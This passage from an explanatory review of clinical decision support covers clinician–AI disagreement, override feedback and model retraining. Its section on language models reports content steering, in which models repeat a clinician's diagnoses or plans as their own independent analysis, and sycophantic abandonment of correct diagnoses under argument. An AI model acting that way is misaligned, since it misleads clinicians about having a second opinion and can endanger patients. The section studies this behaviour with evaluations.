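One way to predict *U* is to train a model to predict the spread of grades, then apply the formula to its output. Raghu and colleagues prove that this is biased when the doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two groups of patients have identical photographs, but doctors who know their medical histories give everyone in one group grade 1 and everyone in the other grade 3. The doctors agree on every patient, but a model with only the photographs would predict a 50–50 split, which gives *U* = 0.5. The researchers instead train the model to predict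 the disagreement directly, and in this example it would learn the correct value of 0.

The direct method predicted disagreement somewhat better, with an area under the curve of 0.781 compared with 0.766 for the best version of the two-step method. The researchers then used a smaller set of images for which three doctors had discussed each case and agreed on a grade. They tested how well each method predicted when the majority of the individual grades would differ from the agreed one. The direct method scored 0.810 and the two-step method 0.790. The direct method's ranking of the images by difficulty was also about as good as one based on five doctors' grades. Doctors could use such a ranking to decide which patients a colleague should see first.

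These tests used past images, and nobody measured whether the extra opinions would have changed patients' treatment. The model also learned from cases where doctors had disagreed, so it may overlook images that nearly all doctors misread in the same way.

A second reader is most useful when the first has made a slip or lacks the necessary skill. If the image is truly ambiguous, another reading only adds another opinion, and the patient may benefit more from a further test or a later appointment, like the one the clinicians in Trondheim arranged. The viewpoint article *Second Opinion Needed* argues that medical AI should be able to answer "I don't know" so that clinicians can seek either more expertise or more data. To choose between them, a clinician needs to know why the case is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is.

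## When the clinician and the system disagree

When a clinician and a decision-support system disagree, the clinician usually has to act before anyone knows which of them is right. Besides accepting or overriding the advice, the two outcomes designers often picture, clinicians may accept part of it, postpone it, or go back to the patient for more information. They can also argue with the system if it is a language model.

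### How intensive-care clinicians used treatment advice

Treatment advice is especially hard to judge because nobody learns what would have happened with another treatment. In sepsis, for example, the best balance between intravenous fluid and vasopressors is often unclear. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians responded to recommendations from the AI Clinician, a well-known model for this decision.

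The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, which evaluates an action by the outcome of the whole series of actions it belongs to. The model divides each patient's stay into four-hour steps and assigns each step to one of 750 states based on vital signs and laboratory values. Each state has 25 possible treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The model learns from past records which treatments tended to lead to survival, and recommends the one with the highest estimated value. The researchers trained their version on 18,143 patients with sepsis. At the time, nobody had tested the model prospectively in a clinic.

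The participants were 15 attending (senior) physicians, three fellows and six advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Each assessed four past patients while thinking aloud. They received no AI advice for the first patient and a text recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's state. For the fourth, a chart compared five treatments and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each one. The researchers picked moments when the model's advice differed from the most common treatment.

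Participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than in words alone. But neither chart affected how often their decisions matched it. They chose the advised treatment for both fluid and vasopressors about 42% of the time in every version, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have happened without the advice.

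The recordings showed four patterns:

| Pattern | Participants | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed all of it when unsure, and otherwise none of it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

The 12 negotiators made 36 decisions with the advice on screen, and the advice made no difference in half of them. In 14 decisions, they agreed with the advice on either fluid or vasopressors, but not both. One participant decided to start a vasopressor as recommended, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. In 12 decisions, they considered the recommended dose and most often rejected it. A few agreed with the treatment but changed its timing. One physician would have started with fluid and moved to the vasopressor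 within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond.

Negotiators were more willing to accept the system's advice when a patient looked stable, because a wrong choice seemed less dangerous. They rated the advice's usefulness 4.6 out of 7, while the other participants rated it 2.8. Seniority did not seem to explain the patterns, since both people in the Trust group were attending physicians.

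Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, but their study could not test whether it led to better treatment. Participants made the same choice as most of the attending physicians in 63% of decisions without the advice and 50% with it. Of the 36 decisions that differed from the attending physicians' choice, only six fully matched the model's. These differences were not statistically significant, but they raise the possibility that clinicians who accept half of a recommendation end up with a combination that neither the model nor most specialists would have chosen.

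Some conflicts came from the form of the advice. Patients in the training data had received little fluid in most four-hour steps, so the model's dose levels were low. One participant compared a recommended 75 mL to "sprinkling water on her". Several participants would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect. The researchers suggest that systems recommend a general strategy unless the exact dose matters, and that they compare the value of starting two treatments together with starting one after the other.

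Eleven participants said they would collect more information at the bedside. One physician who disagreed with the system about fluid would have done an ultrasound scan and raised the patient's legs to test quickly whether more fluid would help. The model had neither result. A disagreement can therefore prompt a clinician to find a missing fact and enter it as a case-level correction.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

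When no quick test can settle a disagreement, a hospital may want a rule for what to do. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, examine three policies that philosophers and regulators have proposed. Their imagined patient is a 75-year-old woman with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but her experienced physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor her without treatment. Guidelines do not resolve the question, because treatment can cause bleeding and a clot this small may not need it.

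One policy is to defer to the system. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that when a system is more accurate than a doctor, the doctor has an epistemic obligation to adopt its verdict, though they worry that this would undermine patient-centred care. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. They suggest that deferring seems reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

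Pozzi and colleagues object that deferring to the system can lead doctors to rely on it without justification, and that a doctor who cannot work out the reasons for a treatment cannot properly answer to the patient for it. The system also lacks information that the doctor has. In the imagined case, the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and worries about taking them again. The system can compare her with similar patients, but may have no way to record that worry.

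A second policy is to let clinicians overrule the system, for instance when they cannot verify its output. Pozzi and colleagues find this demand in the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI and the European Union's AI Act. Overruling protects patients when the system is wrong, but if clinicians did it habitually, there would be much less reason to have the system. If a doctor judges a scan normal and the system detects an abnormality, the doctor may be unable to verify the finding for the same reason that they missed it. If doctors had to reject every finding they could not confirm, they would discard warnings that could correct their mistakes.

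The third policy, which Kempt and Nagel call the rule of disagreement, is to ask a second physician whenever the first disagrees with the system. This gives the patient another trained opinion without letting the system settle the disagreement. But it takes time, and the second physician may overlook the same things as the first. In an ambiguous case like Dr Parker's, the patient's view of the risk of bleeding might be more useful than another physician's opinion.

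Pozzi and colleagues accept that each policy is sometimes right. They object more broadly that people apply these policies without first asking what kind of disagreement they face. The doctor and the system may both be wrong, or each may be partly right, as the sepsis clinicians assumed when they negotiated.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, separate three causes of conflict, using a physician who checks patients for breast cancer with a diagnostic system:

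- **Mistake:** the physician copies a patient's treatment history wrongly, and the system has it right.
- **Malfunction:** the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no symptoms.
- **Disagreement:** the system finds early cancer and the physician does not, but the physician can see how someone might reach the other conclusion.

The first two conflicts are simple to resolve once someone has found the error, because the physician can go with whichever side is free of it. Only the third calls for a policy. All three look the same on the screen at first, so a system can help by showing the inputs and images it used. The clinician can then rule out a copying error or a misread scan before treating the conflict as a difference of judgement.

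### Who answers for the decision

Kempt and colleagues point out that a machine cannot take responsibility for an error, whereas a physician must. Yet physicians may feel they have to justify themselves whenever they disagree with the system's diagnosis. This shifts the burden of proof onto them, even when the system has made an arbitrary error. They may become reluctant to make independent diagnoses, especially of rare diseases.

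Kempt and colleagues suggest that as these systems do more of the work, physicians may remain responsible but receive less of the blame. For example, a doctor who made an error by following a well-tested system would still have to tell the patient and put things right, but colleagues might blame her less than if she had made the error alone. If they would also blame her more for an error made against the system's advice, she would have a reason to defer to it that is unrelated to the patient.

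Hospitals can add to the pressure on clinicians to accept a system's advice. Many systems prompt clinicians for a reason when they override an alert but not when they accept it. For consequential decisions, a fairer record would include the system's output, the information the clinician had and the reason for the decision, whether or not the clinician agreed with the system. It would also help reviewers find cases in which a clinician followed bad advice, which a log of overrides leaves out.

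### A protocol for several rounds of discussion

Physicians usually settle disagreements by exchanging reasons, which Kempt and colleagues thought impossible with the diagnostic systems of 2022. Conversational systems now make such an exchange possible, but it can also lead a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit how often the system's suggestions mislead the user.

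In each round, the clinician sends a list of possible answers and a written message, and the system replies with its own. The clinician decides when to stop. Once someone establishes the true answer, the system adjusts its settings for the next case.

The protocol limits two kinds of error. Counterfactual harm occurs when the clinician has the right answer and the system's list omits it. A complementarity error occurs when the clinician has missed the right answer and the system's list omits it too. Users can define these terms more exactly, for example by deciding whether a clinician "has" the right answer after listing it once or only after listing it in two consecutive rounds.

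A language model gives every possible answer a probability, *p*, and the system calculates 1 − *p*, so a low number means a likely answer. It keeps an answer from the clinician's list if this number is no higher than a threshold, τ. It adds an answer that the clinician did not list if the number is no higher than another threshold, λ. Here is an invented case with τ = 0.80 and λ = 0.60:

| Diagnosis | On the clinician's list | *p* | 1 − *p* | Threshold | On the system's list |
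|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Yes | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Heart failure | Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | No |
| Clot in the lung | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Asthma | No | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 | No |

If the patient turns out to have heart failure, the system has caused counterfactual harm and should be slower to drop the clinician's suggestions. After each case, it updates the threshold:

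new τ = τ + η(*E* − ε), or 0 if the result is negative

*E* is 1 if the error occurred and 0 if it did not, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the error raises τ from 0.80 to 0.895. A case without an error lowers it by only 0.005, so τ returns to 0.80 after 19 such cases. The system updates λ in the same way, using complementarity errors and their own target, δ.

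Noorani and colleagues prove that if both thresholds start at zero, the average rate of counterfactual harm over *T* cases will be at most

ε + (1 + η) / (η*T*)

With the same settings, this limit is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. The same formula, with δ in place of ε, gives the limit on complementarity errors. The guarantee holds whatever the clinician does and however the cases change.

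The guarantee covers the system's lists on average, not any one patient, the clinician's final decision or the written messages. It also does not limit the length of the lists, so a system with a poor model could meet the target by listing nearly everything. Complementarity errors count as a share of all cases, so if the clinician misses the right answer in only 10% of cases, a system with a 10% target could meet it without ever adding a diagnosis. The thresholds also depend on learning the true answer after each case, and a hospital may learn it months later or never.

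The medical test used synthetic patient records, with one language model playing the physician and another playing the assistant. The simulated physician received the patient's age, sex and a few initial symptoms, and kept a list of two diagnoses. The assistant received other evidence. Error rates settled near their targets. The simulated physician abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the researchers allowed more counterfactual harm, and recovered more of the diagnoses it had missed when they allowed fewer complementarity errors.

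This test is a reasonable check that the algorithm works when the other party changes its answers and decides when to stop. It is weak evidence about doctors, who get tired, distrust some tools, and may know things they don't type. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that simulations miss much of this. They also recruited 50 people online for 1,000 trials, but the task was to count shapes in a picture shown for one second. In one version, people who began with the right number in their range lost it in 5.1% of trials when the system's list included it and in 35.3% when the list omitted it. Some of that gap may come from harder pictures, which would mislead both the person and the system.

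### When a model repeats the clinician's ideas

The protocol does not change the assistant's written messages, which are all the clinician sees in ordinary use. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's notes affect such messages. They used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2024 and January 2026, and 21 configurations of eight models. Several configurations differed only in their reasoning setting, which controls how much work a model does on a problem before answering.

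Every configuration analysed each case 20 times under three conditions:

1. **Case alone.** The model received the patient's history and test results.
2. **Expert input.** It also received a list of diagnoses that included the right one, and suitable next steps.
3. **Misleading input.** The list omitted the right diagnosis, and the next steps were ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous.

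In each condition, the model had to give a ranked list of diagnoses and a list of next steps. Whenever it received a clinician's input, it was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The models adopted much of the input anyway. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% when the model had seen only the case to 93.5% after it had also seen the list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues call this content steering, which means that a model adopts more of the clinician's diagnoses or plans than it would have matched without the input, and presents them as its own analysis.

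Content steering is related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, but is harder to notice. A doctor can see explicit agreement, such as "you're right". But if she mentions sarcoidosis in her notes and it appears in the model's supposedly independent list of diagnoses, she may count that as a second opinion when the model has only repeated what she wrote.

In all 21 configurations, expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain probably came from better reasoning and some from copying, but the study cannot separate the two because the right diagnosis was on the list the models saw. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The share fell 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 17.2 points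 for Meta's Llama 3.3, but hardly changed for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The average loss is much smaller than the average gain, but this does not show that sharing notes is safe on balance, because the misleading input was weaker than the expert's. The misleading list only omitted the right diagnosis, which the expert's list named, and the diagnoses it did contain were the expert's own. A doctor firmly committed to a wrong diagnosis might do more damage.

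Real notes had a similar effect. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the lists that clinicians had written in the "Tool to Teammate" trial, which a later section covers. In one of the trial's six cases, nine clinicians had missed the diagnosis. GPT-4o included that diagnosis in 90% of its answers when given only the case, but in 2.2% when also given those clinicians' notes.

The misleading next steps are a more direct danger. Clinicians rated 246 of them for potential harm, from mild to fatal. Misleading input raised the share of these steps in GPT-4o's average answer by 34.2 percentage points, compared with about half a point or less for Gemini 3 Pro. The increase was 15.5 points for GPT-5 without reasoning and 4.5 to 6.5 points across its reasoning settings.

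Some models may also have seen the published cases during training. Lopez and colleagues found no general advantage on older cases, but their results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that familiarity with a case may offer some protection against misleading input. On cases published before the model's training data ended, it included the right diagnosis 74.8% of the time alone and 75.8% with misleading input. On later cases, the share fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. Each group had only about 30 cases, so the evidence is weak, but any such protection would not extend to real patients, whose cases are always new to the model.

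### Arguing with a language model

In the next part of the study, Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose the most likely diagnosis from its list. A "clinician" then argued for the right diagnosis if the model's choice was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it was right. Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected, and resilience is the share of initially right answers that it kept.

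| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% |

A useful system would keep a correct diagnosis when the clinician argues for a wrong one, and change a wrong diagnosis when the clinician corrects it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave in to nearly every argument, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. Even when the argument was for a diagnosis that no expert would have considered, GPT-4o gave up the right one 78.5% of the time. With more reasoning, GPT-5 became much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct.

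Giving reasons affected models in different ways. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned the right diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning the right diagnosis in 42.9% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and in 73.9% when the clinician didn't. Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but they did not test this explanation. A hospital therefore can't assume that training doctors to explain themselves will improve every model's responses.

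Which setting of GPT-5 is better depends on how often the clinician is right. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right at first, and *q* the probability that the clinician argues for the right diagnosis. With resilience *r* and corrigibility *c*, and assuming that right answers survive right arguments:

final accuracy = *a*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*] + (1 − *a*)*qc*

The first part covers cases that the model initially diagnosed correctly. The diagnosis stays correct if the clinician agrees, or if the clinician argues for a wrong one and the model keeps its diagnosis. The second part covers cases that the model initially got wrong, which end with the correct diagnosis only if the clinician argues for it and the model changes its diagnosis to match.

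Suppose *a* = 0.6. For GPT-5 without reasoning and a clinician who is right 80% of the time, the result is 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.543) + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.864, or about 0.82. The other combinations work in the same way:

| | Clinician right 80% of the time | Clinician right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 82% | 51% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 68% | 61% |

The flexible setting works better with the stronger clinician, and the stubborn setting works better with the weaker one. The two settings perform equally well when the clinician is right about half the time. If the model started out right in 80% of cases instead of 60%, the clinician would have to be right about 72% of the time for the flexible setting to match the stubborn one.

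Even in the better setting, discussion improves little on the better party's own answer. The strong clinician would have been right 80% of the time without the model, and discussion raises this to only 82%. With the weak clinician, the model alone would have been right 60% of the time, and discussion raises this to 61%. Most of the benefit comes from ending up with the better party's answer, which someone who knew which party was better could have chosen without a discussion.

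The model's response to a disagreement is still informative if the clinician knows how readily that model changes its answer. Suppose the clinician and the model disagree, and one of them is right, with even odds. If GPT-5 without reasoning switches to the clinician's answer, the probability that the clinician is right rises only to 65%, but if it keeps its own answer, the probability falls to 20%. With more reasoning, switching raises the probability to 81%, and not switching lowers it only to 44%. Clinicians should therefore take notice when a model that readily changes its answer doesn't, or when one that rarely changes its answer does.

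These calculations treat the clinician's accuracy as independent of the model's. In practice, both will often fail on the same hard cases, so the clinician will correct fewer of the model's errors than the formula predicts. The measured rates also come from favourable conditions. The models already had the expert's list, the researchers argued only when the right diagnosis was on the model's own list, and the arguments were short and polished. A tired doctor's half-finished objection might change the model's answer less often, whether the objection is right or wrong.

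### Remedies and what they cost

Lopez and colleagues suggest asking easily swayed models for an answer before showing them the clinician's reasoning, though they did not test this as a remedy. Software could do this automatically by sending the case alone first and saving the reply. This would stop the clinician's notes from affecting the first answer, but not any later answer that combines that answer with the notes. The model would also lose the help of expert input, at least at first. And if the clinician reads the model's answer before forming a view, the model may influence the clinician instead. To keep either first answer from influencing the other, the software could hide the model's answer until the clinician has recorded one.

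The researchers tested stated uncertainty with GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They added a sentence to the clinician's notes saying that the clinician was not confident, told the model that its user was inexperienced, or did both. All three methods restored the right diagnoses that misleading input had removed from the models' lists, and they preserved the benefit of expert input. Software could therefore add such a warning to every request instead of relying on clinicians to admit doubt.

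The warnings did less to put the right diagnosis first on the list, and their effect on dangerous next steps was uneven. Across the three models, the share of mildly harmful steps that appeared in at least one of the 20 runs fell from 53.1% to 20.7%, but the share of potentially fatal ones fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. For GPT-5, one of the methods increased the potentially fatal share from 40.7% to 51.9%. The researchers did not test the warnings during arguments, so the study does not show whether they would improve resilience without reducing corrigibility.

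Another remedy is to run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Lopez and colleagues applied this rule to all 21 configurations:

| Potential harm | Steps repeated in any of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The improvement looks larger than a doctor would experience, because the middle column counts every step that appeared in at least one of 20 answers. A doctor who asked only once would see fewer of these steps. Errors that recur across answers also survive, as shared errors do in a vote among clinicians. With GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps remained.

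The rule required 20 answers to every question, which costs more and could take longer. It also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps that the expert had suggested. A step that appears in only a few answers may be the unusual test needed for a rare disease. A safer design might show such steps separately, with a note that the model suggested them only occasionally, so that the clinician can consider them without mistaking them for the main plan.

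The companies have since released successors to many of the models in this study, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The successors' corrigibility and resilience may be quite different, since altering one setting in GPT-5 greatly changed both. A hospital should measure both for the exact model, setting and instructions its clinicians will use, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes.

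## Turning feedback into safe updates

When a clinician reports a fault in a decision-support system, somebody has to read the report, find the cause, and test and release a fix. This often fails at the first step. When clinicians give a reason for overriding an alert, hospitals keep it mainly for audits, and the people who maintain the alerts may never see it.

### What angry comments revealed

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, happened to notice how frustrated some clinicians sounded in the comments they wrote when overriding alerts. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then tested whether such comments could reveal faulty alerts.

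Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert. The researchers studied the 120 rules with ten or more comments, which had 36,369 comments in total. One reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the rule's logic and the patients' charts, and a second reviewer checked the first reviewer's judgments.

They classed 62 rules as broken because each had fired at least once when its own logic should have prevented it. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for important information in the chart. Together, these 75 rules made up more than a quarter of all rules in use. One recommended beta blockers to patients who already took carvedilol, because the drug list classed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker" and the rule did not include that class. One user replied to it, "you are stupid". Another rule called for blood tests of cyclosporine levels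 in patients who used the drug only as eye drops.

The true number of faulty rules could be higher, since nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer comments. Comments also can't reveal an alert that should have appeared and didn't. But a rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so the result does not mean that a quarter of the alerts were wrong.

A hospital that can't read every comment needs to decide which alert rules to review first. Ranking rules by how often their alerts drew a comment was no better than chance at finding faulty ones. Ranking them with a list of cranky words and punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, compared with about 12 for a random order. A trained text classifier put 17 there, but preparing its training examples took much more work. Partners chose a daily email that sends all comments to the team that maintains the rules, with cranky comments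 highlighted. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, have since used a large language model to summarise override comments.

### One comment, from the bedside to a released fix

One of the broken rules was for patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. The rule was meant to warn doctors if a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or had not been tested in 90 days. A doctor overrode the warning with the comment "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3".

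The table shows a complete process for handling that comment. Aaron and colleagues describe the comment, its cause and the repair. The other details are recommendations.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The prescribing doctor | Overrides the alert and gives a reason | Comment, patient, rule version and the data the rule used |
| Sorting | An analyst on the decision-support team | Groups it with similar comments and judges the urgency | Category, urgency and date |
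| Review | The analyst and a clinician who knows the drug | Find that a text result such as "hemolyzed" triggers the alert | Cause, decision and reasons, even if they change nothing |
| Test | Someone who did not write the fix | Runs the old and new rules on past patients | Every alert that appears or disappears |
| Release | A named senior clinician | Approves the new version, first for one ward | Version, approver and date |
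| Notice | The decision-support team | Tells the doctor who commented, and then all users | Message and recipients |
| Reversal | The analyst on call | Restores the old version if the new one misbehaves | Reason, time and patients affected |

The Partners team changed the rule to fire only when a numeric result was below 3.0. Alerts fell from 977 a week to 474, but that drop does not show that the fix was right. As Aaron and colleagues describe the new logic, it would also miss patients with no recent test, whom the original rule was meant to catch. Even a "hemolyzed" result may deserve a reminder, because burst red cells in the sample make a potassium reading unreliable and the doctor may need to repeat the test. A tester who read the alerts that had disappeared would notice both problems.

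A machine-learned model needs a longer test, including the checks on edited models described earlier. The hospital can also run the new version silently, calculating its output for current patients without showing it to anyone. Before release, the team should decide what would make it return to the previous version, such as a doubling of alerts or a missed case of a certain kind, because people are reluctant to withdraw a version they have announced.

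The message to the doctor who commented is easy to forget, but it shows that the comment had an effect. Aaron and colleagues also recommend putting a contact link in each alert to encourage more feedback.

Partners also monitors how often each rule fires and tracks changes to the rules and to the drug and laboratory codes they use. A sudden change in the number of alerts can reveal a fault before anyone complains. Comments can reveal a rule that has been wrong since its first day, which monitoring for sudden changes can't detect.

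### Why an override is a poor label

Clinicians override alerts for many reasons, and often the overridden alert is correct. Retraining a model directly on overrides, with each accepted alert counted as right and each overridden one as wrong, would be quicker than reading the feedback, but it would label those correct alerts as wrong.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 of 1,243 times. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses to a useful alert, and a model that learned to treat these overrides as alert errors would flag fewer patients who need attention.

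Other alerts are right but come at the wrong time or reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a reminder to check a new patient's home medicines, which fires if the physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. The remedy is to change the timing. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that clinicians used many override reasons to report that the alert was inaccurate, but used others to refer the matter to a colleague who often could not see the note.

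Busy clinicians may give no usable reason for an override. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of them and chose the uninformative "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as a single letter. A hospital with comments like these could not repeat the Boston study.

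Acceptance is no better as a label, because automation bias leads clinicians to accept wrong advice too. A short menu could at least separate "wrong about this patient" from "right, but too late", "I'll deal with it later" and "someone else's job". Only the first would count as a possible error, and a reviewer would still have to check it against the chart. (Where reviewers disagree, the hospital can use the methods for conflicting labels described earlier.)

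### Errors that no single patient reveals

The doctor who saw a potassium of 4.3 could tell at once that the alert was wrong, but some errors are visible only across many patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments to test whether physicians would notice such an error. The 223 participants said they worked as doctors.

Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an unproven drug. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for anyone in the second.

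| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 105 | 118 |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| True effectiveness (0–100) | 50 | 0 |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

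In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and judged it more effective for them. In the second, they rated a useless drug as moderately effective even for the other patients. In the first, how often they gave the drug did not vary significantly with their attitudes to AI or how reliable they thought the system was.

In the first experiment, labelling patients "highly sensitive" led physicians to treat more of them, which made the labels seem correct. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of these patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of them received a drug that worked. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare recovery among only the treated patients in each group. In the second experiment, treating one group more often could not create a difference in recovery, because 70%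 of patients recovered whatever the physician did, but participants still did not notice that the labels were wrong.

Real doctors know more about their patients than a label, and would have reason to question a drug they understood. Vinas and colleagues did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the system. Many probably assumed that someone had, so deferring to it may have been reasonable at first. In other respects the task was easier than clinical work, because participants saw 60 outcomes in one sitting, each immediately after the decision. On a ward, the outcome may come weeks later, and a different doctor may see it.

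A hospital therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a system works. Its own analysts need to compare outcomes across the system's categories, among patients who received the same treatment and were about equally ill. They should also look at patients whom clinicians treated against the system's advice, because those are the cases that can show the advice to be wrong.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

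Outcome data can also mislead analysts once a model begins to influence care. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this problem with a model that predicts death in intensive care. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor believes the prediction and gives comfort care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then contains a death that seems to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it.

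Suppose that in one round of feedback, 100 of 1,000 patients will die whatever doctors do and 900 would survive with treatment. The model has a false positive rate of 20%, so it wrongly predicts death for 180 of the 900. If doctors always withhold treatment when the model predicts death, the record will contain 280 deaths instead of 100. If they do so half the time, it will contain about 190.

Adam and colleagues repeated such rounds using records from 31,269 intensive-care patients. When doctors always trusted the model, its false positive rate kept rising with each update, while the area under the curve stayed about the same. The area under the curve reflects only how the model ranks patients, and the false deaths barely changed that ranking. But they moved the point at which the model predicted death, so it wrongly predicted death for more and more survivors. A hospital that monitored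 only the area under the curve would miss this rise in false positives.

The researchers also compared a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated with one updated every year. The updated model did much better than the old one without the feedback loop, but worse with it. Retraining on only the latest year's data, which is otherwise a good way to keep up with changes in a hospital, was among the most harmful methods. False positives rose more slowly when the original data stayed in the training set and when doctors were more sceptical.

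The simulation is deliberately severe, since every false prediction that a doctor believes ends in death. In practice, a warning more often leads to extra care, which distorts the data in the opposite direction. Suppose 40 of 100 similar patients would deteriorate without extra care. The model gives them a 40% risk, nurses watch them closely, and only 20 deteriorate. A new model trained on those records gives such patients a 20% risk. If the ward reserves extra care for patients above 30%, these patients will lose the care that halved their risk. This repeats the asthma error, except that the earlier model's warnings prompted the extra care.

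Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse this second problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They show that replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to wrong risk estimates, and that a model's actual performance can get worse even as the methods for fitting it improve.

To limit both problems, a hospital should record the score each clinician saw and what they did next, so that analysts can identify outcomes the model may have affected. Adam and colleagues suggest discarding cases whose labels may be wrong, and Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, similarly suggests removing outcomes that may be confounded. But these cases often involve patients the model flagged, so discarding them leaves fewer examples of the patients it is meant to identify. Hiding the score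 from clinicians for a random group of patients would give cleaner data, but it would also withhold warnings that might have helped those patients. A hospital could justify this more easily while it is still unclear whether the score helps patients.

### Better on average, worse for the people who use it

Clinicians who have worked with a model for months learn where they can rely on it and where they need to check. An update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate update can make a person and a model less accurate together. They measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

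compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version was right about 80 of 100 patients, and the developers have two candidates to replace it:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the old version was right (80 patients) | 78 | 68 |
| Right where the old version was wrong (20 patients) | 7 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
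| Compatibility | 0.975 | 0.85 |

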